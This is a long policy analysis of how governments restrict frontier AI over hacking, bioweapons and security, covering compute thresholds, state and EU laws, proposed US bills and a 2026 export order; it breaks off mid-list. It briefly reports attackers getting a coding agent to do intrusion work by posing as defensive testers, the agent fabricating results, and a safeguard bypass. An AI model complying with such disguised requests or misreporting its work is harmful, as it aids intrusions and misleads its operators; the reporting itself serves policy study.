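# Restricting frontier AI for reasons other than existential risk: biosecurity, cybersecurity, fairness and military concerns

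## What counts as a restriction, a slowdown and a non-existential motive

On 12 June 2026 a US government order took two leading AI models offline for every customer in the world, apparently because of concern about hacking, according to the developer's own account, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Governments have begun to restrict frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, mostly for familiar reasons such as crime, weapons, discrimination and rivalry with other states. Some researchers have argued for slowing AI for a different reason, that it might kill everyone or permanently escape human control. It matters to them whether a rule meant to prevent hacking also slows the technology.

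A restriction is any government act that forbids, delays or sets conditions on a step in AI work, from an outright ban to a requirement to file a safety report. A company's voluntary pause is not a restriction, though a pause that officials asked for comes close.

### Existential and non-existential motives

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. A non-existential motive is any reason for restricting AI that would still hold if AI posed no such risk.

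The test classifies motives rather than hazards, because the same hazard can give people both existential and non-existential reasons to restrict AI. An engineered pathogen is one example. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says he and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Disease was the hardest case for them. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but one that would be immensely difficult to bring about because isolated communities would have to die too. A health minister who expects an outbreak to kill ten thousand people can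 act for that reason without deciding whether a pandemic could cause extinction.

Hacking is ambiguous in the same way. A gang that uses a model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom has committed a crime, which police forces know how to handle. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, discusses offensive cyber ability both as a tool for malicious people and as one of the abilities an AI system could use to stop people from regaining control of it.

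The motive for a restriction affects which remedies are adequate. Filters that block harmful requests, or a short list of trusted customers, may be enough for an official worried about criminals. They do much less for someone who fears the model itself, because that danger can begin inside the company before any customer has access.

A law can address both existential and non-existential concerns. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law reproduced in the AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident may involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful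 human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would count as murder or theft in a human, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition thus covers loss of control, the classic existential worry, alongside bioweapons, and sets the same threshold for both, far below extinction. The law therefore easily passes the test for a non-existential motive, though a legislator worried about extinction could also have voted for it.

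### The stages of AI work

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of an AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. For tracking restrictions, it is more useful to start earlier, with the hardware, and to separate a company's own use of a model from everyone else's.

1. **Chips and data centres.** Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips, and few firms can supply them. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the number at one to three companies for many steps of the supply chain. The civilian goods that nuclear exporters control because of their possible use in weapons have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.
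2. **Training.** In pre-training, a model learns from huge quantities of text and other data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines it for particular uses. Rules at this stage often rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which the rule applies. SB 53 sets it at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.
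3. **Internal use.** The company's own staff put the model to work, often before anyone outside has seen it. SB 53 reaches this stage as well: developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
4. **Release.** The company makes the finished model available to outsiders. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish the parameters. In the latter case the result is an open-weight model, which anyone can run and nobody can recall.
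5. **Use by customers.** Banks, hospitals, schools and private persons apply the model to their own purposes, and rules may govern what they do with it.

A restriction can act at one or more of these stages. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, so it also affected internal use. Release comes after a capability already exists, whereas development, meaning the research and training that produce a more capable model, depends directly on chips and training, and increasingly on internal use, because staff use finished models to help build new ones.

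### One-off delays and lower rates

A slowdown means that AI reaches a given level of capability later than it would have without the restriction. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction, so neither rapid nor disappointing progress after a new rule proves whether the rule had an effect.

It matters a good deal whether a restriction delays progress once or lowers its rate. One common measure of progress is the "time horizon", the length of software task that AI agents can complete half the time. Measurements by the evaluation group METR show that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds on them. The table uses a continuation of this trend as its baseline and compares a six-month halt, after which work resumes at the old pace, with a rule that permanently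 halves the growth rate, so that each doubling takes 14 months.

| Growth in task length | No restriction | Six-month halt | Growth rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 21 months | 27 months | 42 months |
| 64 times | 42 months | 48 months | 84 months |
| 1,024 times | 70 months | 76 months | 140 months |

The halt delays every milestone in the table by six months. The delay may be shorter in practice if companies keep buying chips and planning experiments during the halt and then catch up. The lower rate delays the first milestone by 21 months and the last by 70, and the delay keeps growing after that.

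What could lower the rate? Whitfill and colleagues argue that slower growth in computing power would. In their model the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* and on the quality of algorithms *A*, and algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute of their own, *E*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here λ stands for how much extra experiments help, and β for how quickly good ideas get harder to find. After a while the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Compute therefore counts twice, once in training and again in the search for better algorithms. If the split between training and experiments stays fixed, the growth of the time horizon is a constant multiple of the growth of total compute:

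$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\log(E+C)}{dt}$$

In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI capability. They applied it to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. As a result, the forecast date for AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability moves from 2029 to 2033, and the delay for 80 percent reliability is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The slowdown in this forecast has a commercial cause, but a government rule that restricted compute to the same degree would have the same effect in the model.

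The paper tests one of the model's predictions on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in (log) time horizon within families, and about 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The fit is good but the data are thin, and the paper does not call the result decisive. The larger doubt is about the model's assumption that compute, not research labour, limits the development of new algorithms. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research speed up progress without extra chips. If such systems can make up for missing hardware, a restriction on hardware would delay progress less than the model suggests.

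### How a worry becomes a restriction

Many concerns about AI don't lead to any rule. A concern generally becomes a restriction only when there is a visible hazard, an official responsible for addressing it, a legal power, and a stage of AI work where that power can be used.

The hazard has to be something an official can point to, such as an attack, a test result or a demonstration. Ownership means that the hazard falls within somebody's job, so that person will be blamed if it goes badly. The power usually exists already, because new statutes take time, and it was often meant for something else. In June 2026 the hazard was, as Anthropic understood it, a way around one model's safeguards, and the official was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He used an "is-informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter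 required this one company to obtain an export licence. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes how he stretched laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover mere use of a model. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the department withdrew the order on 30 June.

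A legislature can also create a reporting system where none exists. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

An official would find it much harder to justify an order by citing existential risk than by citing a concrete harm such as a stolen database. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible while others think extinction a credible outcome, and they describe the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as unusually ambiguous. Relying on whichever power is available has a drawback, though, because the official will act at the stage that power covers, which may not be the stage where the hazard arises.

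### Where the question came from

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, opened the debate in December 2022 with *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She complained that people who feared extinction from AI would spend a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing the dangerous kind as hopeless. She counted three things as slowing down: reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. She was tentative about whether any of this should happen. She argued more firmly that it deserved thought, and that even a year or two of delay could be worth a lot because safety research, public opinion and geopolitics all change in the meantime.

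Responding to the objection that regulators would misunderstand advanced AI and write the wrong rules, Grace argued that regulators don't need to understand a technology to slow it down. She said that ignorant regulation slows whole industries every day, usually by accident, and that people who disliked genetic engineering held it back without knowing how it works. If she is right, whether a government restricts AI over extinction, hacking or bias hardly affects whether the restriction slows it. But her argument works best for rules that cover a broad area of activity. A clumsy rule on releasing models can annoy many customers without affecting training.

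Another of Grace's arguments supports the opposite conclusion. She modelled the race between AI builders as a game in which a player loses one unit by building and takes ten units from the other by building alone. Each player then does best to build, whatever the other does. She next added a chance that any building destroys everything, and found that at 50 percent each player does best to copy the other. Her payoffs also imply that a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, copy the rival if it is between 45 and 90 percent, and never build if it is above 90 percent. Grace notes that the numbers are made up. But a government that worries about hackers and gives no weight to extinction has, in effect, set the chance of destruction at zero, so it keeps its full incentive to build first even while it limits who may use the result.

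The public argument that followed was largely about existential risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* describes the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments, and the one-sentence statement on extinction two months later. By 2026, employees of leading laboratories had called for the ability to pace frontier development, and Anthropic had endorsed their letter, as thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040.

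Belfield surveyed the AI rules of the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom as they stood in 2024, and observed that national security concerns had driven them, above all the fear that frontier models would help malicious people make cyberweapons and even biological weapons. Evaluators would also test for loss of control, but on Belfield's reading it was not the main reason for the tests. This suggests that security policy or broad public discontent could slow AI development even if governments never accept the argument about extinction.

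National security can also be a reason to have fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate a lead in AI with national security, they give opponents of regulation a nearly irresistible argument. It cites companies' responses to the US government's 2025 request for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon said that dynamic technology and open markets would serve the country's security best.

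## The legal powers governments use, and the stage of AI work each one reaches

Governments can restrict AI with about seven kinds of legal instrument. These range from chip controls, which apply before a model exists, to lawsuits, which usually follow an injury. The table lists the instruments in the order a developer would encounter them.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | What the company must do | Way around it |
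|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Export of an advanced chip | Trade ministry | Get a licence | Smuggle chips, or rent them in a third country |
| Reporting of training runs | Training computation above a threshold | Lawmakers set the threshold; the company does the sum | Notify officials or publish documents | Train below the threshold |
| Security rules for model weights | Possession of a covered model | Mostly the company itself | Protect the weights and describe how | Promise little |
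| Testing before release | A new or substantially changed model | Company, auditor or government agency | Test for dangerous abilities and report the results | Keep the model for internal use |
| Limits on access | An official's view of one model | Trade or security department | Get a licence, or serve approved customers only | Publish the weights before an order arrives |
| Rules on particular uses | Use of AI in, say, hiring or lending | Sector regulator | Assess and document the use | Leave a human nominally in charge |
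| Liability | Harm, or breach of a duty | Court | Pay damages or a penalty | Dispute the cause, or treat the payment as a cost |

### The instruments in practice

Chip controls, which the United States uses mainly against China, can make a large training run physically impossible. Belfield would also restrict access to chips domestically, so that a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them to train a frontier model.

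A duty to report training is weaker, because a company that has notified officials can carry on. Belfield expected such duties to become stricter over time, with notices turning into formal risk assessments and regulators eventually approving each frontier run in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. An auditor could look for undeclared runs by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A slow response may mean that the chip is busy with an unreported run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. The United States has since moved in the opposite direction, ending its federal duty to report training runs in January 2025.

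Security rules protect the weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. RAND grades security from level 1 to level 5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't require any particular level, so a developer with mediocre security can apparently comply by describing it honestly and keeping to the description.

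Testing before release can stop a model only if someone other than the developer has the right to refuse its release. It also leaves a gap while the developer uses the model internally. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company could therefore use a finished model for months to help build its successor before it had to publish the report.

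Limits on access apply to a particular model, as the June 2026 export order against Anthropic did. They suit models that stay on the developer's own servers. For open-weight models, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only when applied at the right chokepoints.

Rules on particular uses, such as the EU's and Colorado's rules against discrimination, apply both to developers who build AI for purposes such as hiring or lending and to the employers and banks that use it. The EU's rules also set standards for the training data. Liability can in principle influence every stage, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to be careful from the start. But a victim normally has to prove that the model caused the injury, and a disaster could cost more than the company owns. Only California's Attorney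 General can sue for the penalties in SB 53, so an injured person would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

### Counting operations

Several of these instruments depend on knowing which models deserve attention before anyone has tested them. Belfield explains that it would be more direct to base the rules on dangerous capabilities, but developers often discover capabilities only after training, or even after release. A company can estimate computation in advance. The usual approximation for pre-training is

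$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the way a network learns. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which gives two operations. Working backwards to find out how to correct each parameter costs about twice as much, which adds four.

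Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data:

$$C \approx 6 \times (4\times10^{11}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 3.6\times10^{25}$$

This model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. To cross the higher threshold, the developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* includes only the active ones, so a very large model can have a relatively low compute total. The formula also leaves out post-training, which counts under SB 53.

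A threshold of 10^25 covers many more models than one of 10^26. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. By those estimates, only three models were above 10^26 as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), and about fifteen more were between the two thresholds.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, which gave lawmakers reason to doubt the higher number (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These models included systems that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The total includes post-training, according to a company clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,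 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

Even with that caveat, the disclosure weakens the case for using computation as a proxy for danger. Kaplan attributes the efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress, and much of the gain comes after pre-training. Radar Digital reports scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5, one of the three models on Epoch AI's list, scored 137, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which is not on the list, scored 149. Test conditions varied, so small differences mean little. On these figures, a threshold of 10^26 would cover GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model.

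SB 53's duties attach to individual models. A company with a single model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", but it does not have to produce a release report or an incident report for a model below the threshold, however capable. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

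When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but said it might miss some powerful models. In June 2026, its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposed 10^25 instead, for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes its training is unusually efficient.

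Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring many capable models back under the rules, but better algorithms could let later capable models fall below that threshold too. The EU partly addresses this by letting its AI Office designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold.

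The disclosure is a problem for efforts to slow AI as well as for reporting duties. backslashN called it "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that would verify compliance by watching large computing clusters. Belfield's plan, which was of this kind, assumed that progress would keep depending on ever larger runs, perhaps 2×10^29 operations by 2030. He conceded that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. Compute still matters, but an inspector who looks only for the biggest runs will miss some of the important ones.

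### The frontier laws and the harms they name

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, because specialised biology models are much smaller than general ones. Developers had to report training runs, security measures and test results to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS finds that most state bills still use the 10^26 threshold as their reference point.

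| Law | Harms it names | Main duties | Power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Report training, security and test results to the government | None |
| EU AI Act | The above, plus large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Yes, with the European Commission |
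| California SB 53 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model, report incidents | None |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus an outside audit | None |

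Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. Both laws use the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's SB 53. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A model that repeats a textbook on bacteria therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law, but one that gives expert-level help in making a weapon may.

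SB 53 requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a basic report when it releases such a model and to report critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this approach "very light-touch".

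SB 53 has slightly more force than a pure disclosure law because a large developer must "comply with" the framework it has published. If the company has promised not to release a model that fails a certain test, breaking that promise is an offence. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Each company sets its own limits and can change them by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

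Illinois adds a binding requirement for third-party audits to this arrangement. According to CSIS, a similar requirement was added to California's bill in July 2025 but removed before the final text, and New York dropped its own after fierce opposition. An auditor can tell the public that a developer has broken its promises, but cannot stop the developer from releasing the model.

The EU goes further in several respects. Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must supply technical documentation and a copyright policy. If a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP or the AI Office designates it, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice specifies these duties in more detail. Its signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious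 cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already considered safe enough or they cannot find suitable experts.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. None of the American state laws contains this power. The Commission's power covers only the European market, so a company could still train the model, and use or sell it elsewhere.

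American legislators have considered stronger measures and dropped them. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were. According to CSIS, the shutdown rule was among the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains one. The measures that survived were closest to what leading companies already did, which suggests that complying takes these companies little time.

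### Constitutional limits in the United States

A government that wanted to do more would face legal obstacles. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal challenges that a licence for releasing models and secrecy rules for AI research would each have to survive.

The First Amendment can protect software as speech, and the leading example is *Bernstein v. US Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as an academic project, and American law at the time treated encryption software as a munition that needed an export licence. He argued that he could not teach or publish his own work without permission, and the district court agreed with him. On Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because it communicates nothing to other people. The case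 is not binding precedent, and the law remains unsettled. Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

A rule that stops speech before it happens is a "prior restraint". Mark and Scher think a secrecy rule for AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, and Mark and Scher worry that a court might not believe this of misaligned AI. The test probably favours restrictions with narrower motives, since a judge can more easily see the immediate danger in a working recipe for a pathogen than in a general method for training better models. If so, the research most relevant to overall AI progress would be the hardest to restrict.

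Licensing the release of a model is easier to defend. Courts tolerate an administrative permit system if it gives applicants procedural safeguards, and Mark and Scher expect such a system to survive even if models have some protection as speech. They consider due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away, a minor problem, though a statute should make clear what a laboratory is entitled to and from what point. They also doubt that anyone would bring a challenge under equal protection, which forbids the government to treat similar parties differently without good reason.

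Their September 2025 analysis concerns a general system with published rules. An official who singles out one company in secret is more exposed on both counts. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticizes President Trump, raises this concern about the administration's recent conduct in a 2026 article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that Trump could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's without publishing a reason.

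The larger obstacle is the lack of a statute. Under the "major questions" doctrine, American courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules for AI would need new legislation. Congress gave such authorisation for nuclear research in the Atomic Energy Act. The Center for American Progress finds no explicit authority for the government's present control over AI releases, and the president's order of June 2026 disclaims any mandatory licensing. Officials have relied instead on export law and on requests that companies hesitate to refuse.

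### Bills that would fill the gap

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to create the missing legal power. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require government testing before release for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Department of Energy would run the tests.

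Two House bills followed in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a serious cyber incident involving two of its models. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A report on Lieu's office website adds that the department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, and that developers would have to build the technical means to comply.

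The other bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is more elaborate and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No American law in force expressly gives an official all three powers. The bill's sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

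1. The Secretary reaches a preliminary view and issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, each time with a new finding.
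4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise.

Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so anyone bound by the order could not use distillation to get around it.

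The FRONTIER Act would also take powers away from federal officials and states. No federal official, including the president, could use any other law to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of catastrophe is nearly the same as California's, so officials could still act on other grounds. For example, they could apparently still use export law to address thefts well below $1 billion or a rival country's access to a useful tool. The bill would bar states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for developers, which make up most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

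Neither House bill has become law. PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *FRONTIER Act*, still listed the bill as "introduced" in late August 2026. If it passed, its emergency power would apply only to models above 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation as technology advances, but could not lower it.

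## Cybersecurity: how hacking ability led to government control of model releases

In early April 2026, no American AI company needed the government's permission to release a model. Three months later, OpenAI was waiting for officials to clear its newest one. Congress had passed no law on the subject, but officials had stepped in because they feared hacking.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it only to selected defenders |
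| 21 May | President Trump drops a draft order with a 90-day government review |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary review of up to 30 days |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off worldwide |
| 26 June | The department readmits some users of Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
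| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on Anthropic |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| August | Officials finish the voluntary framework and keep it secret |
| December | News reports describe a request to pause cryptography research |

### What the models could do

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give the model to organisations that could use it to search their own code, rather than offering it to the public. By early June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Attackers can break in through a flaw until someone repairs it, so defenders benefit from finding it first.

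Attackers had already used a weaker model for spying. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By presenting the work as defensive testing, the group got Anthropic's coding agent to do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also made up some of its results, so the human operators had to check them.

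The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. To take over a range, a model must complete a long chain of steps, and one failure can end the attempt. In April, the institute found that Mythos Preview was significantly better at multi-step attacks than earlier models (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). In May, a newer version took over one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

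The institute has had trouble keeping its forecasts up to date. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The change raises the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

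Such attempts were already cheap before Mythos Preview appeared. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost nothing eighteen months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack. The Centre also found that the models tended to be noisy and therefore fairly easy to detect.

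The AI-run attacks that investigators had seen by then exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. But defenders need time to fix even the flaws they know about. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that frontier models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

### A review that companies could decline

Mythos Preview put the Trump administration in an awkward position because it had promised not to get in the AI industry's way. The administration's first draft of an executive order would have given officials 90 days to review a model. Trump dropped that draft because he worried that it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly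 helped persuade Trump to drop it, and withdrew his opposition once the review was cut to 30 days.

The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three steps.

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
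2. A developer may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

A benchmark avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, which miss capable models that needed little computation. Its drawback is secrecy. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its next model will qualify. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that.

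Another clause states that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that without a statute the administration had little choice about this. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the benchmark is exactly what a mandatory system would need.

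The voluntary design left several gaps. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the time was too short. It also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers. The Brennan Center asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out while officials and a developer still disagreed. On paper the developer could go ahead, but ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic learned that doing so might have consequences.

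### Why a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic had by then released two successors to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was for approved organisations, and Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block help with hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received the Commerce Department's letter, which barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Americans could still legally use them, but within hours both models were unavailable to everyone.

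Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". An "is-informed" letter brings a licence requirement into force at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. From that Friday evening, Anthropic risked breaking the law whenever a foreign national used either model. An online service can usually estimate where a customer is, but location does not reveal nationality. Anthropic could not identify the foreign nationals among its users in time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

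Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to take Fable off the market at home as well. One official had told Axios that the administration first asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release. The official also said the model had to "remain locked down" for perhaps a few weeks while the government strengthened its own systems. If that account is right, the purpose was to give defenders time, and restricting foreign users was incidental.

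Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to do this, partly because nobody outside it knew exactly what it was controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

- **The weights.** Export law covers these most naturally, but ordinary customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people who might be needed to repair the safeguards.
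- **Dangerous outputs.** The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled goods. Instructions for a hacking tool might fit that definition.
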